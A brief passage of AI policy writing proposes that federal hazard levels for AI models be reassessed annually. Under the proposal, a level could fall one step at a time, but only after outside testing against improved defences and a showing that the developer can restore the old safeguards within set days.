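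The Commission could handle such a case because it may consider more than capability when it reassesses a designation. Federal hazard levels could work similarly if the agencies had to reconsider them every year using evidence about defences as well as models. A level could then drop one step at a time, but only after an outside team had tested the model against the improved defences and the developer had shown that it could restore the old safeguards within a stated number of days.
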